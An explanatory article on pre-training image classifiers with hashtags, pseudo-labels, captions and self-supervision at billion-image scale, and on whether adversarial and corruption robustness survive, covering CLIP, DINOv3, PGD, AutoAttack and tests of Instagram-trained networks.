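# Pre-training image models on billions of weakly labelled images, and whether robustness survives transfer

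## What do transfer learning and robustness mean for image models?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as the name of the object in it. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually start with a general-purpose network that someone has already trained on a very large collection of images, often gathered from the web. This first stage is called pre-training. They then train the network further on their own, smaller task, which is called fine-tuning. The whole practice is called transfer learning.

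A model is robust if its answers stay correct when images change in ways that should not matter, whether from fog, a cheap camera or someone trying to fool it. A model's robustness after pre-training does not determine its robustness after adaptation, because adaptation changes the model, either slightly or throughout.

Telling aircraft models apart is a typical small task. Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, collected 10,000 photographs, 100 for each of 100 aircraft variants, mostly from hobbyist plane spotters. Their baseline classifier, which predates the current pipeline, recognised the Eurofighter Typhoon 94.1% of the time but the Boeing 737-300 only 6.1% of the time. The 737 variants differ mostly in length, and counting windows may be the best way to separate them. A third of the photographs are for training, so a developer has 33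 or 34 examples of each variant. That is very few for training a large network from scratch, which is why pre-training is attractive here.

### Three ways to adapt a pre-trained model

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can serve as the starting point. It learned from 400 million web images paired with text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same kind. Pre-training adjusted both encoders so that the lists for a picture and its own text point in similar directions, while the lists for mismatched pairs do not.

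This design allows zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the task. The developer writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a Boeing 737-300, a type of aircraft", and the text encoder converts all 100 phrases into features. For each new photograph, the model predicts the variant whose phrase has features closest to the image's. One of the larger CLIP models gets 36.1% accuracy on the aircraft task this way.

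Linear probing uses the labelled photographs but leaves the encoder frozen. The developer passes each training image through the encoder, records the features, and trains one new layer that computes a weighted sum of them for each class. If the encoder outputs 1,000 features, a probe for 100 variants has about 100,000 weights, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in the encoder. Linear probing reaches 69.4% on the same CLIP model. The features evidently already contained much of the information needed to separate a 737-300 from a 737-400, but classifying with the class names alone did not make use of it.

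Full fine-tuning also adds a new final layer, but it updates every weight in the encoder too. Radford and colleagues note that earlier work had found full fine-tuning more accurate than linear probing on most datasets. They still preferred linear probes for judging CLIP, because full fine-tuning can correct weaknesses left by pre-training and so hide them.

The choice between these methods also matters for robustness. Linear probing does not change how the features respond to a blurred or manipulated image, although the new layer may rely on the more fragile features. Full fine-tuning can change those responses, making the features more or less robust.

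### Three kinds of robustness

Researchers usually measure a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Robustness is accuracy when the images are changed in some way, and researchers study three kinds of change that are easy to confuse.

Adversarial robustness concerns changes that someone designs to cause an error. For example, an attacker might shift the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a 737-300 by an amount too small to notice, computing the shifts so that the model answers "737-400". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

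Corruption robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate when images are degraded in ways not designed to fool it, such as by fog, motion blur or heavy JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the usual test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found a negligible change in how much accuracy networks lost to corruption between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two landmark networks, even though the error rate on uncorrupted images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%.

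Robustness to natural distribution shift is a model's ability to stay accurate on new photographs that differ from its training set, though nobody has altered them. Maji and colleagues' aircraft pictures came from about ten experienced photographers, and the aircraft is generally well centred. A passenger's phone picture of the same plane, taken at an angle through a terminal window, comes from a different distribution. Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on seven collections of naturally shifted images as on ImageNet's own validation images. A model's score on such collections partly reflects its ordinary accuracy, so researchers also measure effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

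A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another, and the gap between corruption and attack is the easiest to explain. Corruption robustness measures average performance under damage that arises without regard to the model, while adversarial robustness measures the worst case over all small changes, including ones tailored to that model. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Suppose that a small change to any of them moves the model's score by the same small amount, up or down. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their combined effect typically grows with the square root of their number, to about 388 times the effect of one. If an attacker chooses every sign, nothing cancels and the effect is 150,528 times that of one. Real networks are not this simple, but the calculation shows how a model can withstand random noise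 and still fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) recounts earlier research establishing that networks can show this combination.

The three are related, however. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already learned to bypass, still made a network's predictions noticeably steadier under everyday changes such as small shifts in brightness or position. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a larger comparison, covering 80 combinations of pre-trained model and training loss on six small tasks, including the aircraft task. Models that ranked high on one test (clean images, corruptions or any of three types of attack) tended to rank high on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. But all of these models were trained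 against attacks during fine-tuning, so the correlation may not hold for ordinary models, and a model can rank high and still lose a lot of accuracy.

The link between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to natural shifts looks weaker. Radford and colleagues summarise work by Taori and colleagues showing that techniques that help with artificial corruptions often bring no consistent gain on naturally different photographs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a later result that the correlation strengthens considerably when the test covers a broad range of corruptions. A model that does well on a test of blur alone may therefore have learned to handle little else.

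### Training against an attacker

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the model trains on examples that an attack generates afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

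Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution that the images come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it, computed in practice over the training set. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each brightness value in the image. ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change in that list, ignoring its sign, and the perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed for that size. There are other ways to measure the size of δ, and robustness under one measure may not carry over to another.

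In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the current model's loss. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training has the same outer problem, with δ fixed at zero.

Budgets are usually written as fractions with a denominator of 255 because a standard image file stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then rescales to run from 0 to 1. Each pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue. With ε = 4/255, the attacker may change every value in the image at once, each by up to 4, or about 1.6% of the full range. A red value of 120 could therefore become anything from 116 to 124.

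Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k} L(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

In this formula, x_k is the image after k steps. The gradient, written ∇, shows whether raising each brightness value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, and the step size α sets how far each value moves. If a value differs from its original in x by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. It also moves any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back inside it. For the earlier red value of 120, with ε = 4/255 and α = 2/255, if the gradient stays positive, the value goes to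 122, 124 and then 126, and the projection returns it to 124.

The step size α must be neither too small nor too large. With α = 0.1/255, ten steps would move the value by only one of its four permitted levels. With a very large α, every value jumps from one limit to the other and cannot settle in between. PGD-K denotes the attack with K steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is the main reason adversarial training takes so much more computation than ordinary training.

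Once the attack has produced its image, the developer updates the weights on that image as if it were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neural networks aren't smooth in this sense and PGD doesn't find exact maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

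### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. A stronger attack can lower it even when the budget stays the same. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. At this budget, it was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

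A weak attack overstates robustness. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it, and both cases count as successes for the model. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute the gradients that PGD requires. A black-box attacker without that access must either send the model many images and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. The same CIFAR-10 network that scored 50.0% under white-box PGD-7 scored 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy without adversarial training. Testing only with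 such transferred examples would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

Croce and Hein showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that white-box attacks can also fail. One cause is a badly chosen step size. Another is the standard loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can make it this confident without changing any of its decisions. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. For one CIFAR-10 defence, an attack using cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while a similar attack with a different loss reduced it to zero.

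Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each defence and risk doing it badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. These three are white-box. The fourth, Square Attack, is black-box. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

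Using several different attacks helped against one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.4% and the four attacks together cut it to 18.5%. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than originally reported for all but one of 49 models from recent papers, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Robust accuracy fell much less for models with standard adversarial training. For example, an ImageNet model with 63.4% clean accuracy fell from a reported 33.4% at ε = 4/255 to 27.6%.

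AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it made robust accuracy figures comparable with a moderate amount of computation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum requirement for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. RobustBench therefore lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score, since another attack may have produced a lower figure.

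## How are image models trained on billions of images without hand-made labels?

People labelled ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs by hand. That is impractical for a billion photographs, so developers who pre-train on web images have used four other signals: the hashtags people put on their own pictures, the predictions of an already trained model, the text that accompanies a picture on a web page, and the picture itself. Researchers call training on hashtags or web text weak supervision because these labels, though free, are often wrong or incomplete. The choice of signal also matters for adversarial training because it determines which loss the attacker tries to increase.

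### Predicting hashtags

*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at Facebook pre-trained networks on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images, using hashtags as labels. The team chose a list of hashtags and collected images that carried at least one of them. They then merged synonyms, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label, and discarded every hashtag that was not on the list. Nobody checked whether the remaining hashtags described the picture.

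The hashtag lists came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A short list of about 1,500 hashtags matched the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a long list of about 17,000 covered nouns in general. For a given number of images, training with the short list gave better accuracy on those 1,000 classes. On a larger version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, the long list gave accuracy about seven percentage points higher. The researchers concluded that matching the labels to the later task may matter at least as much as adding images.

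An image can have several hashtags, and in one of the long-list datasets the average was about two. The network computes a score for every hashtag on the list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss for an image with k hashtags is

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{h \in H} \log p_h$$

where H is the image's set of hashtags and p_h is the probability that the network gives to hashtag h. Suppose a picture carries #bear and #salmon, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is then about 1.61, and it is lowest when each gets 0.5. It seems odd to make two correct labels compete for the same total. The obvious alternative is a separate yes-or-no prediction for each hashtag, but Mahajan and colleagues tried this and got significantly worse results. They suggested that it might need some way of filling in missing hashtags. Someone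 who posts a bear in a river may not tag the river, and a yes-or-no loss would treat the river as absent.

Hashtag frequencies are also very uneven. The most common hashtag on the long list, #fineart, appeared over a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront. The team therefore repeated images with rare hashtags, roughly following a square-root rule, so a hashtag 100 times rarer than another appeared about a tenth as often in training. This raised ImageNet accuracy by five to six points compared with keeping the original frequencies.

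Training a network with 193 million weights on all 3.5 billion images took about 22 days on 336 GPUs. The training run used each image about twice.

To test how much wrong labels matter, the team replaced some of the hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% of them lowered ImageNet accuracy under linear probing by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. But random errors are probably the easiest kind to average out. If users consistently put the same wrong hashtag on the same kind of picture, the network will learn the mistake, and this test doesn't measure that effect.

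The best network reached 85.4% on ImageNet after full fine-tuning, the highest accuracy reported at the time. It had 829 million weights and was trained on 940 million images with the short list, though later papers sometimes credit its result to the full 3.5 billion images. The smaller network trained on all 3.5 billion reached 84.2%. Training the same architecture on ImageNet alone gave 79.6%, so hashtags brought a large gain either way. Hashtags, which may indicate that a bear is in the picture but not where it is, helped less with tasks that depend on position. In locating points on the human body, a network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 65.3, against 67.0 for one trained on ImageNet.

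Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, repeated the approach with 3.6 billion images, about 27,000 merged hashtags and newer networks. Their best network was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and computes features for each patch using information from all the others. They favoured rare hashtags more strongly than the earlier work, so that images with at least one rare hashtag made up 30% of the training examples. The largest model trained on 128 GPUs and reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet after full fine-tuning. A larger transformer that learned from JFT-3B, a private Google collection with partly automatic labels, had already reached 90.5%.

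### Letting one model label images for another

Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set together with a much larger unlabelled one. Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019), in *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, did this with two networks, a teacher and a student:

1. Train the teacher on ImageNet.
2. Run the teacher on every unlabelled image and keep its ten highest-scoring classes for that image. Then, for each class, rank the images by score and keep the top K.
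3. Train the student on the selected images, using the class for which each was selected as its label. Such a machine-made label is called a pseudo-label.
4. Fine-tune the student on ImageNet's true labels.

The ranking in step 2 discards most of the collection, which is useful because many web pictures show none of the 1,000 classes. It also gives every class the same number of images, including bird species that few people tag. In the largest experiment, K was 64,000, so the ranking cut a billion images to a training set of at most 64 million.

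Choosing K means balancing variety against errors. The top-ranked images are simple and almost always correct, while lower-ranked ones are more varied but more often wrong. With about 90 million Flickr photographs as the unlabelled set and a ResNet-50 as the student, accuracy improved until K reached about 8,000. It changed little between 4,000 and 32,000, and dropped beyond that.

The student outperformed a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which scored 76.4%, only after the final step of fine-tuning on the true labels. It scored 75.9% after learning from pseudo-labelled Flickr images and 79.1% after fine-tuning. Another experiment tested the ranking by selecting 8 million images in different ways. Using the images the teacher ranked highest led to a score of 79.2%, compared with 76.8% for random images with a relevant hashtag.

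The best accuracy for a ResNet-50 was 81.2%, using a billion images. The team had collected these images by searching for hashtags related to ImageNet's classes, so they were not unlabelled in the ordinary sense. The teacher had also learned from those hashtags before its training on ImageNet. Using the teacher still improved accuracy. The same student architecture reached 78.2% when it learned from the hashtags directly, and 80.9% when it learned from the teacher's selection under the standard training schedule.

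Yalniz and colleagues mainly wanted to use a large model to improve a small, fast one. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) at Google used a similar method, called Noisy Student, to improve a large model further. They made the student at least as large as the teacher and gave it a harder task. The teacher labels a clean image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from a distorted version of it while the training procedure randomly switches off parts of the student's network.

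This difficulty, called noise, prevents the student from simply copying the teacher's answers, which would leave it nothing further to learn from the unlabelled images. In one test, the teacher scored 84.0%, a student trained with noise scored 85.1%, and a student trained without noise on the unlabelled images scored 84.3%.

The team took its unlabelled images from JFT, another private Google collection, ignoring the labels on its roughly 300 million images. A small network trained on ImageNet sorted the images into classes. The team kept those with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class, and duplicated images where a class had too few. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct. Unlike Yalniz and colleagues, the team trained on true labels and pseudo-labels together, which worked better in their tests than training on one after the other.

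Each student then became the next teacher. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.1% to 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. The final model was two points more accurate than the best hashtag-trained model at the time, and it also did much better on several robustness tests. The largest network took six days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips.

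### Matching images to their captions

Captions can describe almost anything, whereas a teacher trained on ImageNet can only sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, and a hashtag list is fixed in advance. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs by searching for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that popular subjects would not dominate the dataset.

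The researchers first trained a model to write each image's caption, but this was slow because people can describe the same picture in many ways. A simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times as efficiently. Training the model only to match captions to images was another four times as efficient. This matching task uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for distinguishing true pairs from false ones.

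Take a batch of N images with their N texts. Let v_i be the features of image i and t_j those of text j, each rescaled to length one. Their product v_i · t_j then measures how similar their directions are, with a maximum of 1. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\gamma\, v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

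The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all N texts. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for text i. The learned scale γ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and partway through training the similarities are as follows:

| | "737 at the gate" | "bear catching salmon" | "Typhoon at the air show" |
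|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a Boeing 737 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photo of a bear | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a Eurofighter Typhoon | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With γ = 10, the first row becomes 3, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the model gives the 737 photograph's own caption a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67. The bear's caption gets 0.63. The Typhoon's gets only 0.35, because that photograph is currently more similar to the 737's caption than to its own. The average loss over the three rows is 0.64. Doing the same down the columns gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.74 and 0.42 and an average loss of 0.59. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, about 0.62. Random guessing would give log 3, or about 1.10.

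The next update makes its largest correction for the Typhoon, moving the features of its photograph towards those of its own caption and away from those of the 737's caption. The other captions in the batch serve as wrong answers, so the model learns to separate fighters from airliners without a list of classes.

Batch size matters a lot when a model learns by picking out each image's caption from the others in the batch. In a batch of three random web images, the wrong captions are usually easy to rule out. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so a picture of a Typhoon fighter was more likely to share a batch with the caption of another fighter, which is harder to rule out. But a large batch can also contain two pictures that fit the same caption, and the loss then wrongly pushes matching images and texts apart.

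CLIP trained on its 400 million image-text pairs for 32 passes. The largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 GPUs, then trained for one more pass at a higher resolution. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet by zero-shot classification, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which trained on all 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, a later variant that drops the competition within the batch. For each cell of a table like the one above, it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction about whether the image and text belong together. The same kind of loss had worked badly for hashtags, but missing labels are less of a problem here because each image has one text that someone attached to it.

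OpenAI did not release CLIP's dataset. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most public attempts to reproduce or extend CLIP use the LAION collections instead. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes collecting images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. CLIP itself was then used to filter the pairs by comparing the features of each image with those of its text. LAION-5B extended this to 5.85 billion pairs. DataComp-1B, a later open collection of over a billion pairs, also started from Common Crawl. Filtering with CLIP takes little compute, but it tends to remove images that CLIP handles poorly, even if their captions are correct.

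### Learning from images alone

Self-supervised learning uses neither labels nor text. The best-known recent examples, Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, again use a teacher and a student, but the teacher isn't trained separately. Its weights are a running average of the student's, so the two improve together.

In *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the software cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each image. The teacher receives the large crops and assigns each to a mixture of about 256,000 unnamed categories, which the model forms during training. The student has to produce the same mixture from a different crop of the same image. To match a crop of a wing with a crop of the whole aircraft, it has to learn which details belong to which kind of object. In a second task, the student predicts the teacher's output for patches hidden from it.

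The student and teacher could make these tasks trivial by producing the same output for every image. To prevent this, the training method spreads the images in each batch evenly over the categories and adds a penalty when the features of different images are too close together.

When images have no captions, developers influence what a model learns mainly by choosing the images. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million curated web images, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2's features to sort the images into 200 million small clusters, then grouped those into larger and larger clusters until 25,000 remained. Sampling evenly across this hierarchy left 1.689 billion images and reduced the repetition of popular subjects. They added images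 that resembled those in selected research datasets, as well as some public datasets, including ImageNet without its labels. One in ten training batches came entirely from ImageNet.

They tested these choices in shorter training runs. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 84.8% after training on the raw collection, 85.4% with clustering, 86.7% with the images chosen to resemble research datasets, and 87.2% with the full mixture. On iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of plant and animal species, the mixture raised accuracy from 70.1% to 87.0%. So a method that needs no labels still gained a lot from people's earlier decisions about which pictures belong in a research dataset.

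The full model has 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as DINOv2's largest, and its long training exposed a problem. Classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 updates the features of individual patches got worse at marking out objects. Patches began to resemble unrelated parts of the image. The team's remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the current student with an earlier copy of the model:

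$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\|_F^2$$

Each row of X_S contains the student's features for one patch, rescaled to length one, and X_G contains the earlier copy's features for the same patches. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives a table of similarities between every pair of patches. The loss adds up the squared differences between the two tables. The features can still change, as long as the same patches keep resembling each other. The team added this loss only after a million updates, and performance on tasks that depend on position improved within another 10,000.

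A linear probe on DINOv3 reaches 88.4% on ImageNet. The strongest models that learn from captions score slightly higher, with 89.3% for Meta's Perception Encoder and 89.1% for Google's SigLIP 2. DINOv3 does better when position matters. On a test of tracking objects through a video, it scores 83.3 at high resolution, compared with 62.9 for SigLIP 2 and 49.8 for Perception Encoder. Captions, like hashtags, rarely describe where things are. However, DINOv3's training doesn't connect its features to words, so someone has to train a text encoder to match them before the model can do zero-shot classification.

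### The largest datasets and strongest encoders of 2025 and 2026

Most of the largest collections now consist of images with web text. *PaLI* (2022) introduced Google's WebLI, which has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts (the short descriptions that web pages attach to images) in 109 languages. *SigLIP 2* (2025) uses WebLI with a mixture of 90% English pages and 10% non-English pages. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built WebLI-100B, which is ten times larger.

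Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta developed the training recipe in *Perception Encoder* (2025) on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs selected with a method called MetaCLIP. MetaCLIP builds a list of queries from WordNet and Wikipedia, finds the captions that contain each query, and samples from each group (*DINOv2 Meets Text*, 2024). It is close to CLIP's original procedure, and a successor, Meta CLIP 2, extends it to text from around the world. The newest large encoder covered here is from the French company Mistral (*Clipstral*, 2026).

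The table separates the number of distinct images from the number of times a model saw an image in training, since most models see each image repeatedly.

| Model or dataset | Distinct images or pairs | Images or pairs seen in training | Source of labels | Selection and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Radford and colleagues | 400 million | about 13 billion | web text | 500,000 queries, at most 20,000 pairs each |
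| *SigLIP 2* | 10 billion | over 40 billion | alt-text | mostly English pages; filter against social bias |
| WebLI-100B, Wang and colleagues | 100 billion | up to 100 billion | alt-text and page titles | removal of harmful images and personal information; no quality filter |
| Perception Encoder, Bolya and colleagues | 2.3 billion in tests of the recipe | 86 billion for the largest model | web text | balanced by text queries |
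| DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues | 1.689 billion, plus smaller sets | about 4 billion in the main phase | none | clustering and similarity to research datasets |
| *Clipstral* | about 7.6 billion | about 55 billion | paired text | removal of duplicates |

Wang and colleagues trained the same models on 10 billion and on 100 billion image-text pairs, with the same amount of computation, and found no significant difference across the standard tests. For their largest model, the zero-shot error rate on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%. The extra images helped more with subjects that are rare on the web. When a smaller model had to guess where photographs of household items came from, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Using CLIP to keep only the best-matching pairs hurt performance on these subjects because it reduced the cultural variety of the data.

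The training recipe can matter as much as the data. Bolya and colleagues kept their 2.3 billion pairs fixed and changed one part of the recipe at a time. Starting with small images and enlarging them later in training halved the computation without reducing accuracy. They used the saved computation to double the batch size to about 64,000 pairs, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The larger batch may not explain the whole gain, because the model also saw twice as many pairs in total.

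The strongest encoder depends on the task. *Clipstral* compares Mistral's model with 13 other open encoders of up to 4 billion weights. The largest Perception Encoder leads in zero-shot image classification, with Mistral's model second, but Mistral's model is best at finding the image that matches a text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked encoders by how well they work inside chatbots that accept images, and versions of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places.

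Training has also become more efficient. Mistral's image-and-text stage took 6.1 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, or about nine GPU-years. That is less than half of what Mahajan and colleagues needed in 2018, although Mistral's model saw about eight times as many images. But H100s are much faster than the GPUs used in 2018. Mistral also started from image and text encoders that it had already trained in other ways, so the nine GPU-years don't include all of the training.

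## Does training on billions of images make a model robust by itself?

Pre-training on more images generally makes a model more robust to corrupted images, although model size and the choice of images seem to matter at least as much as the number. It does not make a model robust to adversarial attacks. In one early experiment, both kinds of robustness seemed to improve together, but this did not hold when the attack was given more steps.

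### An early test of the Instagram models

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) tested four of the hashtag-trained networks that Facebook had released. They were trained on about a billion Instagram images and then on ImageNet. Orhan compared them with a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same architecture as the smallest of the four. The difference between those two should therefore come from pre-training, although training the Instagram network also took much more computation, which may account for some of it.

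The usual summary score for ImageNet-C, mean corruption error, compares a network's mistakes with those of AlexNet:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here E with subscripts s and c is the error rate under corruption c at severity s. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The table gives this score, accuracy on clean images, and accuracy under three attacks with the same perturbation budget. In the transferred attack, Orhan computed the adversarial examples on a different, smaller network.

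| Training data and network | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Transferred attack | PGD-10 | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.3% | 66.6 | 69.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instagram, same architecture | 82.2% | 51.7 | 78.3% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| Instagram, second size | 84.2% | 48.8 | 80.7% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| Instagram, third size | 85.1% | 47.0 | 82.0% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| Instagram, largest (829 million weights) | 85.4% | 45.7 | 82.6% | 29.7% | 0.0% |

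With the architecture held fixed, Instagram pre-training cut corruption error from 66.6 to 51.7, while clean accuracy rose by only 2.9 points. The lowest earlier corruption error Orhan cites was 60.4.

A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too. Orhan therefore also calculated a relative score, which counts only the additional mistakes that corruption causes. For the matched pair, it fell from 91.1 with the ImageNet network to 65.6 with the Instagram network. The ImageNet network lost almost as much accuracy to corruption as AlexNet did, while the Instagram network lost about a third less than AlexNet. This was a real change from the earlier results of Hendrycks and Dietterich, who had found almost no progress on this kind of measure between AlexNet and ResNet-50.

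### Why the adversarial robustness disappeared

The adversarial attack PGD, run for 50 steps, cut the accuracy of every Instagram network to 0.3% or less. With only ten steps (PGD-10), these networks still classified 30% to 41% of images correctly, although none of them had trained on adversarial examples. The network trained on ImageNet alone got every image wrong under PGD-10.

The longer attack has the same perturbation budget as the shorter one, so nearly every image that survived ten steps had an adversarial example within the budget that the shorter attack missed. The 40.7% in the table shows that these examples were hard to find, not that the network was robust.

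The step size helps to explain why ten steps were too few. Each step moved a brightness value by about 0.009, so a value needed about seven steps in the same direction to reach the limit of 0.06. A few reversals would have kept it from getting there in ten. But the same ten steps defeated the ImageNet network completely, so pre-training does seem to have made the gradient a less direct guide for the attacker. Researchers call the more severe form of this problem gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients without removing the weakness and so looks stronger than it is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient masking as one reason why robust accuracy depends so heavily on the attack's settings.

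Orhan also defines the budget ε unusually, as a fraction of the highest brightness value in the image rather than of the full range. At ε = 0.06, this allows changes of about 15/255 in an image whose highest value is 255, and about 10/255 in a darker image whose highest value is 170. Both are well above the 4/255 common in later ImageNet tests. Orhan ran the 50-step attack only at ε = 0.06, so the networks might keep some accuracy at smaller budgets.

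For contrast, Orhan lists an adversarially trained network whose accuracy fell only from 55.7% under PGD-10 to 47.9% under PGD-50. But Orhan describes attacking only the ResNeXt networks, cites an earlier paper for the adversarially trained network, and does not say whether it was tested with the same attack. The same is true of the 27.9% listed for ALP, a defence that the Instagram networks appeared to beat.

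Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) offer a cleaner comparison in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, because they ran the same attacks on all their adversarially trained models. The most robust, a type of vision transformer called Swin-L, scored 65.9% under a single-step attack, 63.9% under PGD-100 and 62.3% under AutoAttack, all with a budget of 4/255. An adversarially trained model can therefore lose only a few points of accuracy as the attack gets stronger, while the Instagram networks lost all of theirs.

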